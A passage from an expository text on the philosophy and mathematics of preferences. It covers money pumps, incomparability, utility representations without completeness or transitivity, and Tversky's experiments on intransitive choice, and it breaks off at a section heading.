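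Gustafsson extends the pump to people like her by means of gambles. Consider a drinker with a sweet tooth who can't taste a difference of one lump but prefers three lumps to one. A die decides how many lumps she gets:

| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

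Whatever the die shows, the first gamble gives her a cup she likes at least as much as the one she would get from the second, and on a 1 or 2 it gives her a better one, so she should prefer the first. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, which is a strict cycle that someone can exploit. However, if the die is fair, all three gambles offer the same one-third chance of each cup. A drinker who cares only about her chances of getting each cup will be indifferent between the gambles, and she can reasonably attribute the cycle to the reasoning about the die rather than to her taste in cups.

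Warren Quinn's self-torturer, from 1990, is a harder case because every preference in his cycle is strict. He has a device in his body with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or advance one setting for $10,000, but he may never go back. The extra pain of one more setting is negligible, so each week he prefers to advance. At the top he has $10 million and would gladly give it all up to return to 0. This is a dynamic choice problem as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* defines it, because each choice seems to suit his concerns but the series as a whole doesn't.

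Quinn thought that the self-torturer should pick a reasonable stopping point and stick to it. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that at every setting advancing may be better than not advancing, and yet at some settings it may not be what he ought to do. Neither proposal requires him to change his preferences. Gustafsson replies that the preferences are irrational, since his money-pump argument works on preference cycles of any length, but this will not persuade anyone who is more confident in Quinn's example than in the argument's premises.

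A more promising reply builds on Gustafsson's coffee example. A drinker who can't tell one lump from two by taste can still tell them apart indirectly, because two lumps taste the same to her as three, while one lump tastes different from three. The self-torturer might likewise compare two neighbouring settings with a third and discover that one of the two hurts more. He must then ask whether $10,000 makes up for the difference. If the pain at the top is the sum of the pains that the steps add, and he would pay more than $10 million to be rid of it, then at least one step adds pain that he would pay more than $10,000 to be rid of. To defend his preferences, he must deny that the pains add up in this way.

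### Aumann's objection to completeness

In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought that, like other axioms, it describes real people inaccurately, but he also found it "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint", and he worked out a utility theory without it. Karni and Vierø (2020) quote him with approval in *Comparative Incompleteness*. They imagine a patient choosing between a treatment that offers 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and one that offers 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first treatment and 13.5 for the second, which favours the first. But the patient may be unsure whether she should trade years for quality by multiplying them, and then the calculation won't settle her choice.

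Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. On this view, a person can have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing them all. A counterexample to completeness therefore requires a pair of drafts that the manager has compared carefully and still can't rank.

### A corrected typo

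The *small-improvement argument* is meant to supply such a pair, using the misspelling test for incomparability. Let A be the precise but curt draft and B the friendly but sloppy one.

1. The manager prefers neither A nor B.
2. Someone corrects a typo in A, and she prefers the corrected draft, A+, to A.
3. She still does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If she had been indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to B.
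5. So she was not indifferent. A and B are incomparable for her, and her preferences are incomplete.

Ruth Chang compares a career in law with one in philosophy. If neither is better, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary need not make the legal career better than the philosophical one.

Raleigh objects that step 4 assumes transitivity. We could just as well assume completeness, in which case the manager must be indifferent between A and B, since she prefers neither. She prefers A+ to A but not to B, so her preferences are not transitive. We can therefore use the same three judgments to refute either axiom by assuming the other, and Raleigh concludes that the argument doesn't show which to give up. This is right, but a utility function requires both axioms. If the manager's judgments are reasonable, she can reasonably lack a utility function, whichever axiom she violates.

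She can still choose sensibly. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that judgments of this kind are always compatible with a ranking that is complete and has no strict cycle. Here she might be indifferent between B and each version of A while preferring A+ to A. She could then pick A+ or B from the three drafts, because she prefers no other draft to either one.

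### Why the typo does not settle it

Donald Regan rejects the judgments the argument starts from. In his view, a fully rational manager would never be justified in holding all three, and should say only that she is uncertain how the drafts compare. She may then have a utility function without knowing it. This diagnosis is plausible if she has only skimmed B, but less so if she knows both drafts by heart and no fact about them could help her.

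Others attribute such cases to the vagueness of "better than". Like "bald", it may have no sharp boundary, so that there is no definite answer to whether A is better than B, worse or equally good. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish this indeterminacy from true incomparability. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability, which Wlodek Rabinowicz doubts in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. If Broome is right, several rankings fit the manager equally well and no fact determines which one is hers.

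Joseph Raz takes the judgments at face value. In his example, a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist finds neither better, and Raz concludes that the two careers' values are not comparable. Philosophers often call such options *incommensurable*, but the word has other uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that James Griffin also applies it to "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A manager who always puts accuracy first and breaks ties by brevity and tone has incommensurable values in Griffin's sense, but she can still rank every pair of drafts.

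Chang agrees with Raz that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but she thinks they are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls *parity*. Applied to drafts, her argument is roughly that we can start with a draft so bad that B is plainly better, and improve it in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until it becomes A. If no such step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A is comparable with B.

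The reasoning resembles that in the coffee cup example. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable", as the paradox of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap". *Parity and Comparability* raises a different worry, that the premise about tiny steps assumes what Chang needs to prove. Even if Chang is right that parity is a fourth relation, it would not give the manager a utility function, which can represent only better, worse and equal.

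### A money pump for options one cannot rank

If incomparability also costs the manager money, then perhaps she should get rid of it, whatever its source. Chang gives the simplest argument that it does. The manager exchanges A for B, since she doesn't prefer A to B, and then exchanges B for A with $1 less, since she doesn't prefer B to that either. But her preferences don't require her to make the second exchange, and if she stops at B she has lost nothing.

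Gustafsson wants a money pump that an agent is rationally required to go along with. Suppose the agent owns A and a freelance writer owns B, and the agent can't rank the two, even if one comes with an extra dollar or two. She knows in advance that the writer will make up to four offers and leave as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | What she has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, $1 poorer |
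| 2 | A, $2 poorer |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B, $1 poorer |

If she refuses them all, she keeps A for free. Gustafsson reasons backwards:

- At offer 4 she can't rank A against B with $1 less, so neither choice would be irrational.
- At offer 3 she can have B for certain. Refusing might leave her with B and $1 less, which is worse, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. So she should accept.
- At offer 2, therefore, she is really choosing between A with $2 less and B. She can't rank these, so again neither choice would be irrational.
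- At offer 1 she can have A with $1 less. Refusing might lead to A with $2 less, which is worse, and can't lead to anything she prefers. So she should pay.

She pays $1 for a draft she could have kept for free. At offers 1 and 3, the argument depends on a precautionary rule against taking any path that might end worse and can't end better.

Gustafsson derives the rule from Chang's simpler case, in which an agent exchanges A for B and then B for A with $1 less. The two exchanges are irrational as a whole, so one of them must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then A is gone and she doesn't prefer B to A with $1 less. The first exchange must therefore be irrational, even if she then stops at B, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she actually does afterwards.

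### A policy that avoids the loss

Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the claim, common in AI safety, that theorems show agents must maximise expected utility or risk losses of this kind. He proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than one the agent has already turned down. A manager who follows this policy refuses offer 1, and so can't accept offer 2, which is worse. If she also refuses offer 3, she can't accept offer 4. She ends with A or B and pays nothing.

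If her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead, the policy never makes her act against a preference. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. She would not have done so if both were worse than X. Now suppose the policy rules out Y because it is worse than X, even though she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options are then worse than X, which contradicts her having turned X down.

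The candidate with cyclic preferences can follow the policy only by acting against one of them. Once she has turned down B, the policy forbids her to take C at the dean's last offer, even though she prefers C to the A she is holding.

Gustafsson answers that rationality does not require the manager to follow the policy once she reaches offer 4. There she chooses between A and B with $1 less, and she prefers neither to the other. Her only reason for ruling out B with $1 less was that she could have had B for free, and she no longer can. That lost chance is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad investment, and she would not be irrational to ignore it.

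Even if we grant this, it is hard to see why she should pay at offer 1. Gustafsson's argument requires her to guard against a choice merely because it would not be irrational, and he holds that she should guard against it even if she is certain that she won't make it. But if she knows that she will keep to her policy, paying the dollar does not protect her from anything.

The policy affects her later choices. Once she has turned down A for B, she will refuse A with $1 less, even though she previously could not rank that against B. The more options she turns down, the more she will behave like someone with complete preferences. But this behavior depends on what she has already refused, and another manager with the same preferences could refuse different options and so make different choices later.

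*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) defends completeness without appealing to trades. Suppose lives a and b are incomparable, and a+ is slightly better than a. Two lotteries each use a fair coin to assign lives to two people. In the first, one person gets a and the other gets b, and the coin decides who gets which. In the second, both get a+ on heads and both get b on tails. The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, an even chance of a+ or b instead of a or b, so it seems better overall. Yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first, because small improvements don't make incomparable outcomes comparable. This is a contradiction if one lottery can be better than another only when at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. A defender of incomparability can reject that principle on the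 ground that improving everyone's prospects is reason enough to prefer a lottery. The argument also concerns what is good for several people, so it has less force against a manager who can't rank two drafts for herself.

If the case for completeness fails, so does part of the case for transitivity. Gustafsson's argument against strict cycles doesn't depend on completeness, and it still applies to anyone who would pay something for what she prefers and won't act against her preferences to honour a plan. But his argument for full transitivity assumes completeness. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C, violates transitivity without a cycle, and Gustafsson can fault her only for not ranking A against C. The candidate in the dean's office therefore has good reason to reconsider her preferences. The manager who can't choose between a curt draft and a sloppy one, however,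 may be reasonable and have no U* to estimate.

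## How preferences can be represented when an axiom fails

The manager can't rank the precise draft A against the friendly draft B, but she prefers A+, the corrected version of A, to A. No single utility function represents these preferences. Several substitutes exist, and they differ mainly in how much of her preferences one can recover from the numbers.

### Numbers that work in one direction

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness. The price is a weaker kind of function. A *one-way utility*, which economists also call a Richter–Peleg representation, satisfies two conditions:

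- If x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y).
- If x ~ y, then u(x) = u(y).

The reverse implications can fail. For the manager, u(A+) = 2 and u(A) = 1 are valid values, and u(B) can be any number. If u(B) = 1, B has the same number as A, although she is not indifferent between them. If u(B) = 1.5, B has a higher number than A, although she doesn't prefer it. Someone who sees only the numbers can't tell which comparisons reflect her actual preferences.

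The option with the highest one-way utility is always *undominated*, meaning that she strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it. But other undominated options may have lower numbers. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, show that no single one-way utility can pick out all the undominated options on every menu. To pick out both drafts on the menu of A+ and B, a function would have to give them equal numbers. It would have to do the same for A and B, so A+ and A would also have equal numbers, even though she prefers A+. If her preferences are transitive and have a one-way utility, there is a suitable function for any given menu, but a different menu may need a different function.

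On a countable set, such as the set of all possible drafts, a one-way utility exists exactly when no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. This condition is weaker than transitivity. For example, someone who prefers draft A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C, violates transitivity but still has a one-way utility, which assigns 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C.

Aumann worked with lotteries, where the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes. He also claimed a converse, that on a menu of finitely many lotteries and all their mixtures, every undominated lottery has the highest average for some one-way utility. Trying all such utilities would then find every defensible choice. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that the converse is false as stated, but true if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if one assumes a stronger form of continuity.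 He published another corrigendum in 2019.

### Several utility functions at once

A *multi-utility representation* keeps the information that a one-way utility loses. It uses a set U of functions, with x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. Let u₁ stress precision and u₂ friendliness:

| Draft | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 10 | 1 |
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 |

A+ has a higher u₁ than A and the same u₂, so the manager prefers A+ to A. The two functions rank B and A in opposite orders, and likewise B and A+, so she can't rank B against either. She would be indifferent between two drafts only if they had the same u₁ and the same u₂. The undominated drafts are A+ and B.

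Every transitive preference in which each option is at least as good as itself has a representation of this kind. For each option z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so no function in the set gives x a lower value than y. If x ≽ y fails, then u_y gives y the value 1 and x the value 0. The proof doesn't use continuity, so it also covers the lexicographic manager of Debreu's counterexample. For A+, A and B, the proof gives three functions, while the table has two. Because the number of functions isn't fixed, one should be careful about reading them as separate selves inside the manager.

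The same mathematics applies when a manager has a complete ranking that her assistant doesn't know. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) discusses methods that retain every model that is consistent with a person's answers so far, and count x as "necessarily" preferred to y when all of those models agree. Suppose options have scores on three criteria and the manager prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If equal scores on a criterion never affect a comparison, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but we can't infer how she compares (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2). More questions would narrow this set of models, but they would not narrow the set of functions in the table if she has already considered both drafts and still has no ranking.

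### The version for lotteries

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved the counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for preferences that may be incomplete. It represents preferences by a set U of utility functions, with p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U, where E_p[u] is the average of u over the outcomes of lottery p. This representation exists if preferences are transitive, count each lottery as at least as good as itself, and satisfy independence and continuity. Continuity here means that if two sequences of lotteries converge and pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, the same holds for their limits. The theorem assumes that the outcomes form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite set meets.

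They left open whether the same result holds for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, drawn from an arbitrary set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, proved that it holds if the set is countable but can fail otherwise. The result therefore holds for gambles over written drafts, because the set of possible drafts is countable.

More than one set U can represent the same preferences. The preferences stay the same if we multiply any function in U by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include weighted averages of the functions already in U. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, generate the same collection from both. So a finite set that represents the manager's preferences among gambles on the three drafts must include rescaled copies of both u₁ and u₂.

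Suppose someone writes a compromise draft M, with a value of 4 on both functions. None of the other three drafts dominates M, because it is friendlier than A+ and more precise than B. But a coin toss between A+ and B averages 5 on u₁ and 5.5 on u₂, so the manager prefers the toss to M. M is also never best on any weighted average of u₁ and u₂. With weight w on u₁, M has 4, A+ has 1 + 9w and B has 10 − 10w, and at least one of the last two always exceeds 5. Aumann's converse therefore concerns menus that include mixtures, because on a menu of single drafts an option can be undominated without being best on any weighting.

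Giving up completeness also means giving up part of continuity. Suppose a blank page has a value of 0 on both functions, and a gamble yields A+ except for a one-in-a-million chance of the blank page. The gamble's average on u₂ is just below 1, so the manager doesn't prefer it to A, although she prefers A+ to A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom doesn't allow a strict preference to vanish after so small a change. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) cites a more general result, David Schmeidler's 1971 theorem that on a connected space, a transitive preference with at least one strict ranking must be complete if weak preference survives limits and strict preference survives small changes. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) extends such results to weaker forms of transitivity and describes them as somewhat "negative" for anyone who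 wants to model incomplete preferences.

Preferences are harder to represent when probabilities are uncertain too. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, studies sets of pairs, each with its own probabilities and its own utility function, and notes that such a set is typically not convex. For example, suppose that in one pair the chance of a new chairman is 0.2 and B has a utility of 0.2, while in another both figures are 0.8. Multiplying probability by utility and averaging over the pairs gives 0.34 if there is a new chairman and 0.16 if there isn't. Both events have an average probability of 0.5, so the implied utilities of B are 0.68 and 0.32. The value of B now depends on whether there is a new chairman, which it did in neither pair.

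### Rules for choosing among the undominated

A multi-utility representation tells the manager's assistant to discard A, but not which of A+, B and M to deliver. One could add a rule:

| Rule | Choice from A+, A, B and M | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of u₁ and u₂ | A+, with 11 | A common unit for the functions |
| Highest minimum of u₁ and u₂ | M, with 4 | A common unit and a common zero |
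| Majority of the functions | Tie between A+, B and M | More functions; it may then produce a cycle |
| Advice from someone who cares most about friendliness | B | An adviser who respects her own rankings |

The first two rules use information that her preferences don't contain. Doubling u₂ gives a pair of functions that represents exactly the same preferences, but B now has the highest sum, 20. The minimum rule has the further drawback that it selects M only when gambles are unavailable, since the coin toss has a higher minimum.

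Nishimura and Ok analyse the advice rule in detail. The manager first discards every dominated draft, then takes whichever remaining draft the adviser ranks highest. The adviser's ranking must be complete and transitive, and must agree with the manager's preferences wherever she has them. The rule selects a single draft unless the adviser ranks several equally highest. However, the choice among undominated drafts depends on the adviser's judgment, so another equally qualified adviser could send the board a different draft.

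### Differences below a threshold

In 1956 Duncan Luce proposed to represent a person who can't detect small differences by an ordinary function u together with a threshold ε:

- x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + ε.
- x ~ y exactly when u(x) and u(y) differ by at most ε.

Preferences of this form are *semiorders*. If the manager notices only differences of more than 5 points in accuracy, she is indifferent between drafts scoring 70 and 74 and between drafts scoring 74 and 78, but prefers the draft scoring 78 to the one scoring 70.

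She doesn't even have a one-way utility, because that would also have to give equal numbers to options between which she is indifferent. Gorno and Monteiro point this out for complete semiorders with intransitive indifference. But if she says she sees no difference between 70 and 74 because she can't rank them, rather than because she thinks they are equally good, the scores themselves are a one-way utility.

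However, a threshold can't account for every failure to rank. Suppose someone corrects A twice, and the manager notices and welcomes each correction but can't rank B against any of the three versions. In Luce's model, the best and worst versions of A would be more than 2ε apart, while B would lie within ε of both. No utility for B can meet both conditions, so the manager's difficulty in comparing B with A comes from something other than an inability to notice small differences.

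When she fits the model, choosing is straightforward. Nishimura and Ok show that their theory includes a rule that accepts any option within ε of the best. She may choose 74 or 78 from the full set, but if 78 is unavailable, 70 also becomes acceptable.

One can often recover the finer ranking as well. In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) tries to infer a person's true preferences when mistakes have made the observed ones intransitive. His rule ranks x at least as high as y if every option at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, and x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as. The manager prefers 78 to 70 but not to 74, so 74 ranks above 70. She prefers 78 to 70 but does not prefer 74 to 70, so 78 ranks above 74. The coffee drinker used the same indirect comparison to tell one lump from two. In a strict cycle of three options, the rule ranks no option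 above another.

### A function of pairs

The usual remedy for strict cycles is to assign a number to each ordered pair of options instead of to each option. Let f(x, y) measure how strongly the manager prefers x to y, with x ≽ y exactly when f(x, y) ≥ 0. The function is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that f(x, y) = −f(y, x). Her majority cycle then has f(A, B) = f(B, C) = f(C, A) = 1. Any complete preference has such a function, with 1 for a strict preference, −1 for its reverse and 0 for indifference, so a theory needs further conditions on f to explain anything.

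Amos Tversky's *additive-difference model*, from 1969, does so. The person compares two options criterion by criterion, weighs each difference, and adds up the results:

f(x, y) = δ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + δₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y))

Each δ is increasing and treats advantages and disadvantages alike, so that δ(−d) = −δ(d). In this example, the manager's original three drafts have scores from 0 to 2 on accuracy, brevity and tone: A has (2, 0, 1), B has (1, 2, 0) and C has (0, 1, 2). A is ahead of B by 1 on both accuracy and tone, and behind by 2 on brevity. The same differences occur, on other criteria, for B against C and for C against A.

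| Weight of a difference d | f(A, B) | Her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| d | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | Indifferent between all three |
| √d | 1 − 1.41 + 1 = 0.59 | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A |
| d² | 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 | A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A |

If she weighs differences in proportion to their size, the model reduces to adding up scores, and she has a utility function. If large differences count for less than their proportional weight, her preferences follow the majority cycle, and if they count for more, the cycle runs the other way. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 regret theory has the same form, with possible states of the world in place of criteria. In regret theory, large differences count for more because a person especially regrets missing a much better outcome.

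Some decision-aiding methods would cancel these preferences instead. In a simplified version of the ELECTRE III method that Cailloux and Destercke describe, x is at least as good as y if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and trails by less than 2 points on the other. Each winner in the manager's majority cycle trails by exactly 2 points on its losing criterion, so the method removes every preference in the cycle and leaves her unable to rank any pair. This is an improvement if one would rather explain to her why she has no ranking than why she has a circular one.

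### A lottery that nothing beats

Peter Fishburn extended functions of pairs to lotteries in the 1980s with his *skew-symmetric bilinear utility*. To compare lotteries p and q, one multiplies f(x, y) by the chance that p yields x and the chance that q yields y, and adds up the products over all pairs:

F(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) f(x, y)

The manager weakly prefers p to q exactly when F(p, q) ≥ 0. If f(x, y) = v(x) − v(y) for some function v, then F(p, q) is the expected utility of p minus that of q, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

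Each draft in her cycle loses to another, but she does not prefer any draft, or any other lottery over the drafts, to a lottery that gives all three an equal chance. Compared with getting A for certain, this lottery has no advantage if it yields A, a disadvantage of 1 if it yields B, and an advantage of 1 if it yields C, so its average advantage is (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0. The average is also 0 against B and C, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

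The unbeaten lottery gives the three drafts equal chances only if the preferences in the cycle are equally strong. Each draft's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. If f(A, B) = 1, f(B, C) = 2 and f(C, A) = 3, the probabilities are 2/6 for A, 3/6 for B and 1/6 for C. Against A, for example, the lottery's total is −1 × 3/6 + 3 × 1/6 = 0.

An unbeaten lottery exists for any finite set of options. f can serve as the payoffs in a game like rock, paper, scissors, where two players each pick an option and one wins what the other loses. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least the value of the game, whatever the other player does. The value is zero here because the game is symmetric, so that strategy is an unbeaten lottery. Nash learning from human feedback uses the same idea in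 AI.

The representation has odd consequences for someone who finds independence compelling. In the cycle with equal strengths, the manager prefers A to B, but if each is mixed with an equal chance of C, she prefers the mixture that contains B. When the A mixture is compared with the B mixture, A against B contributes 1/4, A against C contributes −1/4, and C against B contributes −1/4, for a total of −1/4.

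The unbeaten lottery also doesn't protect her from losing money, because she would still pay to exchange whichever draft she drew, as in Gustafsson's money pump with a draw by lot.

Fishburn's formula uses real numbers, so it can't represent one consideration mattering infinitely more than another. *Nonstandard Nontransitive Utility on Mixture Sets* removes this restriction, without assuming transitivity, by letting the function of pairs take values in a larger number system that contains the reals.

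### Giving up both axioms

A manager might judge one draft at least as good as another only when it matches or beats the other on accuracy and at least one more criterion. She then prefers A to B, because A is better on accuracy and tone, and B to C, because B is better on accuracy and brevity. But she can't rank A against C, because A is more accurate and worse on every other criterion. Her preferences are therefore neither complete nor transitive.

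*Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation* (Nishimura and Ok, 2016) represents such preferences by a collection of sets of utility functions. In the *maxmin* version, x ≽ y exactly when the collection contains some set U such that u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. The manager's collection has two sets, {accuracy, brevity} and {accuracy, tone}. Adding {brevity, tone} gives majority rule and its cycle. With only one set in the collection, the formula reduces to an ordinary multi-utility representation, and with only one function in that set, it reduces to an ordinary utility function.

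The theorem covers every continuous preference on a compact metric space, provided each option is at least as good as itself. For lotteries, Leonetti proves a related result in which p ≽ q exactly when every set in the collection contains some function u with E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u]. This result assumes only independence and that each lottery is at least as good as itself. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) takes such results as support for a strong connection between violating the axioms and needing more than one utility function.

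This generality is also a weakness. Continuity rules nothing out on a finite set of drafts, so any pattern of pairwise answers has a maxmin representation. No set of answers could therefore count against the theory, and the theory cannot be used to predict the manager's answer about a pair that the manager has not yet compared.

Predicting a stakeholder's choices requires further assumptions about how she chooses. In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok use two relations. The core relation contains the rankings she is sure of, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The revealed relation contains her choices from pairs of options, and is complete but may be cyclic. The two relations must be consistent. For instance, if she chooses x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, she must be willing to choose x over z.

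When the menu is larger, she first discards any option that is surely worse than another. She may then choose anything in the *top cycle* of the remaining options, which is the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. The order of these steps matters. Suppose A, B and C form her usual cycle, and A− is a copy of A with a typo added that still beats B. Then A− beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and A beats A−, so the top cycle of the full menu includes all four drafts. Discarding A− first prevents her from choosing it when the same draft without the typo is available.

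But she may still choose any of A, B and C, so the theory predicts nothing about the menu that caused the problem. Nishimura and Ok mention narrower rules from voting theory, such as the uncovered set, and concede that no one can show in advance that their own rule is the right one. They also say that economists have yet to see how the model performs in consumer theory and game theory.

Nobody can observe which rankings the manager is sure of, either. Several core relations may lead to the same choices. Nishimura and Ok identify the largest, which attributes to her as little indecision as those choices allow, so she may be more undecided than it suggests.

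## Experiments on whether people's choices are transitive

A model needs a function of pairs or a rule for top cycles only for people whose choices are sometimes intransitive. Psychologists and economists have used two main experimental designs to find out how many people that is. In one, they offer a person the same pairs of options repeatedly and look for cycles. This design tests transitivity directly, but people don't always give the same answer twice, so the conclusion depends on how the experimenter explains the variation. In the other, a person spends a series of budgets at different prices, and the experimenter checks whether any single utility function could have produced all her purchases. This design tests several assumptions at once and measures how badly they fail.

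### Tversky's gambles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reports the best-known experiment with repeated pairs. Tversky imagines an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. She therefore follows a rule that sounds sensible: she picks the applicant with the higher IQ if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. If three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience respectively, she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third on experience, but the third to the first on IQ.

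Tversky built five gambles that might tempt people into the same pattern. Each paid a sum of money with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The subjects saw each payoff as a number but each probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff. The difference in probability between a and e is hard to miss, so he expected these subjects to choose e, which offers the better chance of winning.

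He first invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a screening session and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern, which meant choosing the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and choosing e over a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks. At each session they chose between the gambles in every pair four times, making 20 choices per pair in total. He mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. The students could not say that they were indifferent. At the end of each session they played one of the gambles they had chosen, and its outcome was their only pay.

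The first subject chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent. But he chose a over e only 15 percent of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight subjects formed a cycle, and the result was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. One subject explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

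Because of the screening, the experiment can't show how common people with intransitive preferences are. Tversky acknowledged this and said he wanted to know whether anyone would make reliably intransitive choices, and under what conditions. A further test with 36 new students suggests that the conditions matter a good deal. With the original gambles, 13 met the screening criterion. Only 6 did when he widened the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in payoff.

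### Why a cycle may be noise

A cycle in one round of answers is weak evidence of intransitive preferences. Suppose the manager ranks the drafts A ≻ B ≻ C but presses the wrong button one time in ten. She produces a cycle if she slips only on A against C (probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081) or only on the other two pairs (probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009). So about 9 percent of her rounds contain a cycle, although her ranking never changes. If she tosses a coin for each pair, 25 percent do, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

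Tversky dealt with this by repeating each pair and counting x as preferred to y if the subject chose it more than half the time. If P(x, y) is the probability that the subject chooses x over y, *weak stochastic transitivity* requires that P(x, z) be at least 1/2 whenever P(x, y) and P(y, z) both are. Anyone with a fixed ranking who chooses wrongly less than half the time on every pair satisfies this condition, as does anyone who fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing x over y is a logistic function of their difference in utility. Occasional mistakes therefore can't explain a clear violation.

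A person whose ranking changes from day to day can violate weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose the manager judges the three drafts by accuracy on a third of days, by brevity on another third and by tone on the rest, and that these criteria rank the drafts A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B respectively. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but over many days she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Majority voting can produce a cycle for the same reason.

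In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that researchers had been using the wrong test for this reason. Their own example is an academic adviser who always meets her student at the nearest of three places, but teaches in a different building each day. They proposed to ask whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, with any probabilities attached to them. If so, every three options must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

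P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose the manager's ranking puts x above y 90 percent of the time and y above z 90 percent of the time. Both must then hold at least 80 percent of the time. Whenever both hold, her ranking also puts x above z, so P(x, z) must be at least 0.8. In general, P(x, z) must be at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1, which is the inequality rearranged.

The two conditions can give opposite verdicts, as the manager and a second adviser from the same article show:

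| | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager whose criterion changes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, passes |
| Second adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Passes | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, fails |

The second adviser looks more consistent, but no mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices.

### Tversky's data again

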